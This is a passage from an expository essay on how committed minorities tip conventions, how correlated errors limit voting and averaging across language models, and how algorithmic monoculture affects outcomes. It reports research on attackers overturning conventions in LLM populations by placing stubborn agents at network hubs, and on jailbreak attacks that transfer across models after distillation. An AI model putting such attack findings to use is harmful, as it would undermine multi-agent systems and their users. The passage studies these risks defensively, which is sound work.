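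A gap protects a convention much less if people sometimes act out of character. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, right at Granovetter's tipping point. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, only a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation. But when people sometimes joined too early, held back or dropped out by mistake, with an average error rate of 3 per cent, all the crowds reached full participation in about 25 steps. Crowds of 1,000 took about ten steps, while groups of ten remained unpredictable because they had larger gaps and fewer chances for someone to cross them by mistake. Errors never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded, across all the averages and spreads tested.

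### Committed agents in the naming game

A threshold model takes each person's willingness to change as given, whereas in the naming game it comes from what agents have heard. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) started with a population in which everyone used one word, "kip", except for a share p who were committed to "bola". The rest followed the usual rules.

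Let a, b and c again be the shares of agents who know only "bola", only "kip" and both, now leaving out the committed agents. In a very large population,

da/dt = −ab + c² + ac + (3/2)pc

db/dt = −ab + c² + bc − pb

The terms without p describe the ordinary game. The term pb counts "kip" agents who learn "bola" from a committed speaker. The term (3/2)pc counts agents who know both words and drop "kip" after a successful game with a committed agent. Such a game succeeds when the committed agent speaks, or when the other agent speaks and happens to pick "bola".

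When p is small, most agents who learn "bola" soon meet someone who says "kip", and they forget the new word. With 5 per cent committed, the equations settle at a state where about 89 per cent of the population still knows only "kip", fewer than 6 per cent know both words and about 1 per cent have converted to "bola". As p rises, more agents know both words, and they weaken "kip" because they sometimes say "bola" instead. "Kip" disappears once p passes a critical mass of about 9.8 per cent, although 65 per cent of the population still knows only that word just below this point.

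In a finite population, even dissenters below the critical mass will eventually overturn the convention by chance. But the time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so doubling the population roughly squares it. Above the critical mass, the time grows only logarithmically, so doubling the population adds a fixed amount.

The figure of 10 per cent depends on the rules. If only the listener changes its memory after a game, the critical mass falls to about 7 per cent, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports values between 10 and 40 per cent when individuals vary more in how committed they are. In *Network resilience* (2020), commitment changes as agents interact. A wider spread in the strength of the dissenters' commitment then means that they need a larger minority if commitment wanes,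 but a smaller one if it grows.

A reluctance to give up words can also make a convention easier to overturn. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2022), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, let agents meet in groups of two to five, using records of face-to-face contact among 327 people at a French high school. When everyone in a meeting knew the word spoken, they dropped their other words only with probability β. With β at 0.336, a single committed agent, chosen at random, overturned the convention in 95 per cent of runs. With β at 1, as in the ordinary game, the minority remained a minority. This is probably because successful use of the old word normally makes agents drop the new one. If they keep both, the new word has time to build up.

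### Twenty-one per cent failed and 25 per cent succeeded

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for a tipping point among 194 people recruited online. They randomly assigned the participants to ten groups of 20 to 30, in which anyone could meet anyone else. The players named faces for money under much the same rules as in Centola and Baronchelli's earlier experiment.

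Once everyone in a group was using the same name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one. They ran five trials, each with two groups of the same size. Confederates made up less than 25 per cent of one group and between 25 and 31 per cent of the other.

All five smaller minorities failed, including one of 21 per cent. On average, only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name in the final round. The five larger minorities each won over most of the other players. Between 72 and 100 per cent adopted the new name when the minority was 25 to 27 per cent, and all of them did when it was 31 per cent. In one case, a failed minority and a successful one differed by a single person.

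Before the experiment, Centola and colleagues modelled players who remember a fixed number of recent rounds and choose the name that would have paid best in them. With a memory of 9 to 13 rounds, the model correctly predicted 80 per cent of the players' choices. With a memory of 12, it predicts a critical mass of 24.3 per cent in large populations.

A quarter is enough, even though players switch only after seeing the new name more than half the time, because each player sees a small sample. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name, about one player in 70 will by chance have met it in at least seven of the last 12 rounds. At 15 per cent, only about one player in 1,500 will. These players start using the new name, so others meet it more often, and this growth can sustain itself once the dissenters make up around a quarter of the group. Longer memories make such samples rarer and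 raise the critical mass, though it stays well below half even with memories of more than 100 rounds.

The clean division between failure and success is good evidence that a tipping point exists. Ten groups are too few to fix its value precisely, and Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25 per cent to be universal. The players had no attachment to the old name beyond the money. When the researchers added a bias towards the established convention to their model, the critical mass rose only slightly, but a model can't show how strong such attachments are outside the laboratory.

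The number of dissenters needed also depends on how long they have. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated agents that adopt whichever option has been more common among their neighbours. The committed agents moved around the network by swapping places with neighbours. In many of the set-ups, they converted everyone if the simulation ran long enough. A minority that fails to overturn a convention in a short experiment may therefore succeed in a longer one.

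### From one agent in 48 to 16 in 24

Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test on copies of language models. They started each group with every agent using the same letter and remembering only successful games with it, then introduced agents that always chose the other letter. The critical mass ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent for Llama 2, which is a majority of 16 in a group of 24.

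The two extremes are not a strict comparison of models, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five and had a different time limit. Much of the range also comes from which letter was the convention, because overturning the letter that a model's groups favour took more committed agents than overturning the other. The agents were equally uniform in both cases, so a convention's robustness depends not only on uniformity but also on whether the convention agrees with the bias that the copies share.

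### Where the dissenters sit

In the experiments above, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead placed simulated agents on networks. The agents chose words using tables of probabilities that Flint's team had extracted from four models released in 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B). The researchers simulated up to 100,000 agents to study how groups reach agreement and 10,000 to study how dissenters overturn it. For each of 11 pairs of words, they looked for the smallest share of committed dissenters that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs.

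On their most uneven network, half of the agents had only four or five links, while the best-connected 2.5 per cent had between 36 and 100. The median critical mass was about 3 per cent when the dissenters occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they sat at random positions and 35 per cent when they had the fewest links. Passaro and colleagues point out that an attacker could overturn a convention just by putting ordinary but stubborn agents in well-connected places, without tampering with any agent or message.

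These three figures represent about the same share of the group's conversations. The best-connected agents have 55 links on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole population, so 2.6 per cent of the population (the unrounded median) placed at the hubs takes up about 16 per cent of the places in conversations. So do 16 per cent of agents chosen at random, and so do the least-connected 35 per cent, who have about four links each. On a second network, where links were spread more evenly, the three medians were 6, 13 and 15 per cent of agents, and each works out at about 13 per cent of the places. This calculation is rough because the medians combine results from different models and words, but it suggests that the dissenters' share of conversations matters more than their number.

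Hubs therefore make a convention easier to overturn if an attacker can choose its position in the network, and harder to overturn if newcomers start at the edges. In both cases the agents follow the same choice rules and differ only in their positions.

The shape of the network affects the critical mass even when dissenters are placed at random. The table gives the median critical mass when all agents are linked to each other and when each agent has four fixed partners. "Favoured" means the word that a fully linked group of agents running that model tends to settle on.

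| Model | Favoured word, all linked | Favoured word, four partners | Other word, all linked | Other word, four partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for QwQ when it starts from its less favoured word, testing a fully linked group would overstate how robust a sparse one is. For Llama's favoured words, such a test would understate the sparse group's robustness, so which network is more robust depends on the model. In 27 of the set-ups the researchers tested, no share of committed dissenters below 95 per cent overturned the convention.

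For three of the four models, fully linked groups also agreed fastest, and groups whose members had four partners each agreed slowest. The largest difference was for QwQ with "she" and "he", where groups with four partners per member took about 12 times as long as fully linked ones. With 16 partners per member, no QwQ group took more than 1.8 times as long as a fully linked one. Llama was again the exception, with the order reversed for three pairs of words.

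In a few cases, the network changed the outcome. Large Llama groups never settled on "young" or "old" when fully linked, but they always agreed when each agent had four fixed partners. When the researchers reshuffled the partners before every game, the groups again failed to agree, so keeping the same partners must have made agreement possible. With GPT-4o, fully linked groups of 100,000 always chose "she" over "he", while groups with four partners per agent always chose "he".

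Passaro and colleagues tested only two words at a time. When more conventions are available, dissenters can sometimes move the population to the one they want by first moving it to another, which changes how many dissenters are needed.

### When people want different things

People often have competing interests, unlike copies of one model, and the office with two messaging apps shows how this affects a committed minority. Suppose all 100 people use Ping and value both apps equally. Each person will switch to Chirp only once at least 50 of their 99 colleagues use it, so 34 committed Chirp users would convert nobody and it would take 50 to convert the rest of the office.

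In the earlier office of 60 Ping fans and 40 Chirp fans, each person values a match on their favourite app twice as much as a match on the other. Chirp fans switch to Chirp once 34 colleagues use it, but Ping fans switch only once 67 do. If 34 of the Chirp fans are committed, the other six follow them, but the change stops there, leaving the office split 40 to 60. Different preferences have made the old convention easier to disturb but harder to replace, and the office loses the coordination that a convention should provide.

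*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports experiments on groups of people whose preferences gradually shifted away from an established norm. Each person had to weigh the benefit of abandoning the norm against the cost of not conforming. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 per cent of the groups. This is consistent with Granovetter's warning that prediction requires the whole distribution of thresholds, not just the average, because researchers who set the payoffs know far more about that distribution than someone watching a real crowd.

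The people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and more averse to conformity. A uniformly cautious group may therefore keep a norm that all its members would like to abandon. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* makes a similar point about collective action, where those who go first are often worse off for it even when everyone has reasons to change.

A more varied population will not always change more easily, though. In a threshold model of environmental norms, *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) found that the same intervention could cause widespread change, do little or produce a backlash, depending on how preferences were distributed and how much each person gave up by adopting the new behaviour. Change was easier when many people disliked being better off than others, and harder when many disliked being worse off or cared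 only about themselves.

Group identity can also be an obstacle, as Ehret and colleagues indicate in the title of their 2022 paper, *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*. If using an app marks someone as belonging to one camp, that person has a reason to keep it even after most colleagues have switched. In the office example, this would work like a stronger preference, raising one camp's thresholds without bringing the other camp closer to agreement.

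### When a convention deserves to fall

Diversity protects a convention most clearly when some agents will never follow the dissenters, or when the dissenters can reach only a small part of the group. It makes a convention easier to overturn when some agents are ready to switch early and others are ready to follow them, with no large gap in readiness between them. An attacker who knows where these agents are needs fewer allies than one who knows only the group's average readiness.

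A high critical mass can be good or bad, depending on the convention. If a group uses a safe procedure for checking payments, a high critical mass makes it hard for a few hostile agents to replace it. But if the procedure has a flaw that only a few members have noticed, the same resistance to change keeps the flaw in place. People may also create too much resistance themselves. When Andreoni and colleagues let participants set the cost of not conforming, they set it too high, which caused harmful norms to persist.

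Copies of a language model can have the same problem without choosing it. In Passaro's groups of 10,000 Llama agents, between one and 32 committed agents were enough to overturn the less favoured word in six of nine pairs, whereas overturning a favoured word typically took thousands. Nothing in the game made the favoured words better. If one of them were harmful, it would be just as hard to overturn, and a few dissenters could overturn a better alternative soon after the group adopted it.

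## When different agents make the same mistakes

A group can outvote its members' mistakes or average them out if the members fail on different cases. The argument for a varied population depends on this, but agents with different makers, training or skills can still fail on the same cases. Whether they do has to be tested by comparing the agents' errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer. Suppose an odd number of jurors vote, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time in a jury of 3, 75 per cent in a jury of 11 and 98 per cent in a jury of 101. If p is below one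 half, a large jury is almost always wrong.

The theorem requires jurors' errors to be independent, meaning that one juror being wrong does not change the chance that another is wrong. It doesn't require jurors to differ in background or ability.

Some cases are harder than others, and that alone can stop jurors' errors from being independent. Suppose every juror gets the right answer in 45 per cent of trials, but misleading evidence in the other 55 per cent leaves each juror with only a 40 per cent chance of being right. The average juror is right 67 per cent of the time, but a very large jury is right only 45 per cent of the time, because it gets all the misleading trials wrong. This happens even if the jurors never speak to each other, and discussion could spread errors further.

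### Three guesses and their average

When agents guess a number, an identity relates the group's error to how much its members' guesses differ. Suppose a warehouse holds 100 parcels and three agents guess 80, 110 and 140, for an average of 110.

| Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the average guess |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 900 |
| 110 | 100 | 0 |
| 140 | 1,600 | 900 |
| Average | 700 | 600 |

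The group's squared error is (110 − 100)² = 100, which is also 700 − 600. In general,

group's squared error = average squared error − spread of the guesses

where the spread is the average squared distance from the group's guess. To prove it, split each agent's error into its distance from the group's guess plus the group's own error, then square and average. The cross terms cancel because distances from an average add up to zero. The social scientist Scott Page called this the diversity prediction theorem.

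Replacing a member of a group usually changes the average error as well as the spread, so adding diversity does not always reduce the group's error. If an agent who guesses 170 replaces the one who guessed 110, the spread rises from 600 to 1,400, but the average squared error rises from 700 to 2,300, so the group's squared error rises from 100 to 900. If the new agent guesses 80 instead, the spread and the average squared error both rise to 800, and the group's guess is exactly right. Both new agents add diversity and guess worse than the agent they replace, but only the second one's error offsets the errors of the others.

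Three agents who all guess 110 have no diversity, and their group squared error is also 100. The identity implies that the group's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors, but it can be larger than the best member's. With guesses of 80, 140 and 170, the agent who guessed 80 has a squared error of 400, less than half the group's 900.

### How many agents are ten agents worth?

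Averaging works best when errors are unrelated. Suppose each agent's error averages zero over many cases and has variance σ², and that the errors of any two agents have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always rise and fall together. The variance of the sum of n errors is nσ², plus rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

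σ²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ² divided by the number of agents. So the actual group does as well as a smaller group of independent agents, whose size is

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the effective number of agents. With r = 0.3, ten agents count as 2.7.

| Correlation | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
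| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between agents' errors is r, a group of any size is worth at most 1/r independent agents. At a correlation of 0.3, adding ninety agents to a group of ten helps about as much as adding half an independent agent, whereas reducing the correlation to 0.1 would nearly double the value of the original ten.

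The limit exists because correlated errors behave as if each had a shared part and a private part:

error = √r × shared part + √(1 − r) × private part

Averaging across agents reduces the part of the error specific to each agent, but not the part they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses this formula for a hidden score that determines whether a language model gets a question wrong.

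The correlations between pairs of agents' errors are not enough to predict how often a majority vote will be wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that these correlations do not determine how often all the agents are wrong together. Suppose three agents face four equally common kinds of case. In one group, all three agents fail on the first kind, and a different one fails on each of the rest. In another group, no agent fails on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the rest. In both groups, each agent is wrong half the time and any two agents' errors are uncorrelated. But the majority vote is wrong 25 per cent of the time in the first group and 75 per cent in the second.

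### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers sometimes try to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. They run all the versions and use the output that most of them agree on, a method called N-version programming. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes that experiment and repeats it with AI.

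In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification without communicating. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

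Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation in 1985, which needs no communication between programmers. Let h be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a particular input. If two people work separately, both versions fail on that input with probability h². Averaged over all inputs,

chance that both fail = (average h)² + variance of h

Independence predicts only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

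Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails only on a random half of those. A single version then fails on one input in 200. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in 40,000, but here they do so on one in 400. A majority of three versions fails on half of the hard inputs, just as a single version does, so voting does not lower the failure rate.

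Varying the method of working can help more than varying who does the work. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions written using two different methods. The second term becomes the covariance between the two methods' failure chances, which is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The premise that different agents fail in different circumstances therefore depends on whether they find different cases hard.

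### The same program, written by AI

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million new inputs, 27 of these never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's 15 conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. Using different coding tools did little to prevent joint failures.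 Where both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of the 158 pairs made with different tools (55%) and 34 of the 52 pairs made with the same tool (65%).

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team of three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that N-version programming is useful, but voting seems to have prevented few of the failures caused by the shared mistake. Their counts fit a single fault that made 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. If so, the fault accounts for about 157 of the average program's 387 failures, and voting removed only 26 of these, because 31 per cent of teams had at least two programs with the fault. Voting removed nearly all of the other 230, most of which came from one very bad program that any two better ones could outvote.

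### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

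Among these older models, the more accurate ones tended to agree more when wrong, a discouraging trend that held even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models from the same company. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

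Two models may choose the same wrong answer because they share a defect, or because that answer would tempt almost anyone. Kim and colleagues calculate chance agreement as if all wrong answers were equally tempting, so their figures do not separate the two explanations. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for each pair, estimated from how often the other models agree on a wrong answer. The distinction matters more for choosing which models to combine than for counting votes, because the vote goes wrong either way.

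*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared mistakes can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. When models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting had no way to identify it.

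The 98.4 per cent probably overstates the models' knowledge, because when many models guess at a multiple-choice question, at least one is likely to be right by chance. Chen tested this by asking the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. When the models had options to choose from, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When they had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that every model got wrong.

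Chen also gave mathematics questions to 67 models available in mid-2026, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2 per cent, so neither voting nor choosing one model's answer could have got those questions right. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would be wrong on only about 2 per cent. Seventeen is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

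Numerical estimates show the pattern that Eckhardt and Lee described. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to make rough estimates of quantities. Different models' average errors on the same questions had correlations of 0.41 to 0.83, while the errors that remained after subtracting those averages were almost unrelated. If the average errors had been independent, averaging 14 or 15 models would have reduced them by a factor of almost four. In three of four comparisons, it hardly reduced them at all. An audit suggested that mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the shared errors.

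Shared errors greatly reduce the effective number of agents. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured 17 models that answer questions about images and found average correlations of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. Even with the lower correlation, the formula above gives an effective number of only 1.8. The paper's own method gives just under three.

Estimates of how many independent models a group is worth need to be based on how often the models make the same errors, not how often they give the same answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concludes that five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones, based on how often their answers agreed. Five perfect models would always agree, so this method would count them as one.

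Different models still vary more in their errors than copies of one model do. Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer each from three models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 among the repeated answers and 0.42 among the different models, so the three answers were equivalent to about 1.2 and 1.6 independent ones, respectively. The mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average, with a range of 1 to 5 points depending on how he divided the answers. So the premise holds to some extent for language models, but buying from several companies gives much less independence than you would expect from the number of companies.

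### Attacks that work on many models

Hostile users look for weaknesses, so robustness against them depends on how many different attacks they need. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates the smallest number of attacks that would together get harmful answers from every model in a pool. For eight models, that number ranges from one, if a single attack works on all of them, to eight, if no two share a weakness.

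Developers often improve a model by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The researchers looked at what happens when several models learn from the same teacher. In a pool of eight models from five companies, the average number of attacks needed fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after the models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus. In a less varied pool of six, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

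These numbers could also be lower because the models became easier to attack without becoming more alike. Results from another pool, of ten small models, give some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the models' individual resistance to attack fell by 5 per cent, while the number of attacks needed to break 85 per cent of the pool fell by 15 per cent. Testing one model at a time would therefore miss much of the change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can only give an upper bound on the number of attacks needed, because a better search might find a smaller set.

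### When every firm uses the same ranking

In a monoculture, many users or agents rely on the same or closely related systems, so one fault can affect all of them. The usual worry is an unexpected shock, like a disease in a field of identical crops. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even without such a shock.

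In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the algorithm's. The table gives a firm's expected payoff under the Mallows model, a standard one in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

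| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if both used their own rankings. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, whereas with separate rankings the second firm may correct the first one's mistake. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7 per cent of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6 per cent when neither does.

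The general theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Otherwise the firm that hires second gains nothing from using an independent ranking. Second, that firm must do better when its rival chose with a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the Mallows model always meets both conditions, but they also give models that do not. In one common model, it makes no difference whether the firms share a ranking.

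The loss can be small. It is less than half a per cent in the table and about 4 per cent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. For a related hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The loss also disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the lack of a second opinion.

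Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by having 20 language models score real résumés. In their simulated job market, firms hired the least suitable people when they all used the same randomly chosen model, and the most suitable when each used one of the latest models. The latest models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

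Averages can hide what happens to individual applicants. When 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter and chose their models at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had selected applicants independently, about 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared error may not explain all of the difference. But when all the firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired tended to get jobs they liked better, because the same people could choose between several offers.

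### Can different models still carry a common risk?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that giving agents different models may not be enough to remedy a monoculture if the agents respond to each other. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity.

They suppose that each agent causes some harm on its own and also follows its peers:

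agent's harm = private harm + λ × average harm by the others

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far agents defer to each other. Averaging this equation over all agents gives

average harm = average private harm/(1 − λ)

In a large group, the private harms average out. If λ is fixed, the average harm is higher than it would be without deference, but it barely varies.

Now suppose that agents defer to each other more in a crisis. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, private harm averages 0.15, and λ rises from 0.1 in normal times to 0.6 in a crisis, which happens 3 per cent of the time. The group's average harm is 0.167 in normal times and 0.375 in a crisis. It averages 0.173 over all periods and 0.292 over the worst 5 per cent. Adding more agents does not reduce the gap between these last two averages, even if each agent runs a different model and their private harms are independent.

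By comparison, in Nagaraj and Lee's example of a shared model, a fault strikes every agent in 3 per cent of periods and adds a harm of 1. The average harm is then 0.18 overall and 0.75 in the worst 5 per cent of periods. They chose all these numbers for illustration, so the numbers do not show how large either risk is in practice.

The common risk in this theorem arises because the agents defer to each other more when their shared environment worsens. Reacting to the same environment is not enough to create it. Nagaraj and Lee describe the agents as sharing no model, prompt or tool, but the agents share the crisis and the rule for responding to it. Letting each model have its own λ would not remove the problem, because the harm in a large group would then depend on the average λ. Different models would help only if some became more independent in a crisis as others became more deferential.

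Nagaraj and Lee assume that AI agents defer more under stress, but they call this a conjecture, and nobody has tested it. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee on a simulated market, in which language models without special instructions followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for financial professionals. When instructed to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd more often in cases where doing so was profitable. Nagaraj and Lee propose repeating the experiment with shorter deadlines or conflicting information to find out whether stress raises λ.

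If it does, dividing the agents into separate groups would help, provided the groups faced crises at different times. With 16 such groups, the gap between the overall average and the worst 5 per cent of periods falls from about 0.12 to 0.02. A market-wide panic would hit all 16 groups at once, so dividing them would give little protection.

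## Whether mixed teams solve problems better than strong ones

An agent that fails on different cases from its teammates can correct their mistakes, but it may also be weaker than they are. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that a team can still gain from including it. In their model, a random group of capable solvers usually beats a group of the best individuals. This result, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability", spread well beyond economics. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, report that it was used to support a diversity requirement at UCLA and in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

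### Searching a ring

The solvers search for the highest value on a ring of points. Each solver is a short list of step lengths. It checks the point that lies ahead by the first length on its list and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries the next length, returning to the start of the list after the last, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value.

Here is a ring of ten points, where point 1 follows point 10.

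| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 30 | 20 | 95 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 35 | 60 | 90 | 10 |

A solver with the steps (1, 3) starts at point 1. It rejects point 2, which is lower, and moves to point 4, which is higher. From there it can check only points 5 and 7, which are both lower, so it stops with a value of 50. A solver with the steps (5, 2) also starts at point 1, but it moves to point 6 and stops there with a value of 70.

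If they work in turn, the first solver gets to point 4 and the second carries on from there to point 9, which is worth 90. Neither can improve on that, so the search ends. The pair does better than either solver alone or any number of copies of either, but it misses point 3, which is worth 95, because neither solver can take a step of four.

Hong and Page used a ring of 2,000 points with random values between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 12, which allows 1,320 solvers. They scored each solver, and each group, by the average value it reached from all possible starting points. The table gives averages over 50 trials.

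| Group | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

The best solvers do worse as a group because they are alike. On one of Grim and colleagues' rings, the nine best solvers had only five different step lengths between them, whereas nine random solvers would have about 11 of the 12 possible. Random solvers in this model are also almost as good individually. In one of Hong and Page's runs, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. If the weakest solvers were much worse, it would be harder to choose between a diverse team and a team of the best solvers.

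### What the theorem assumes

Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain the simulation. It has these conditions:

1. Every solver is competent. It never ends at a worse point than it started from, and running it again from where it stopped changes nothing.
2. The problem is hard, so no solver reaches the best point from every start.
3. No point except the best one traps every solver. Wherever one gets stuck, another can move on.
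4. A single solver has the highest average score.
5. The groups come from a large pool, which can supply many copies of each solver.

Given these conditions, the random group beats the group of the best solvers at some group sizes. The mathematician Thompson explained the proof with dice in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Suppose there are six kinds of solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws pick a random group, and only about one such group in 1,500 is missing a kind. By condition 3, a group with all six kinds always finds the best point. Ten thousand throws give a larger pool, and the best fifty solvers in it will almost certainly all be copies of the single best one. By condition 1, the copies all get stuck wherever one of them does, and by condition 2 that sometimes happens.

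### Is the theorem trivial?

Thompson mainly objects that this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The random group contains every kind of solver, including the best one, so it is expected to beat that solver working alone.

Thompson also found an error. If two points have the same value, solvers can move back and forth between them without reaching a higher one, which satisfies condition 3 as Hong and Page wrote it but leaves the group stuck. The theorem must also assume that no two points tie. The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited 'diversity trumps ability' study* reports Page's reply that he and Hong had left this assumption out of their sketch of the proof, and that ties have zero probability when values are random. The added assumption repairs the theorem, as Thompson accepts, but it does not answer the charge that the theorem is trivial.

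The theorem also does not answer Hong and Page's original question, which was whether a firm with 1,000 applicants should hire 20 high scorers or 20 people picked at random. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the theorem in effect compares one applicant with a group large enough to include everyone it needs. Hong and Page do say that the best solvers are identical only because they present a simple version of the theorem, and that in a more general version the best solvers are similar but not identical.

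Romaniega illustrates the conditions with four points, a to d, and three solvers.

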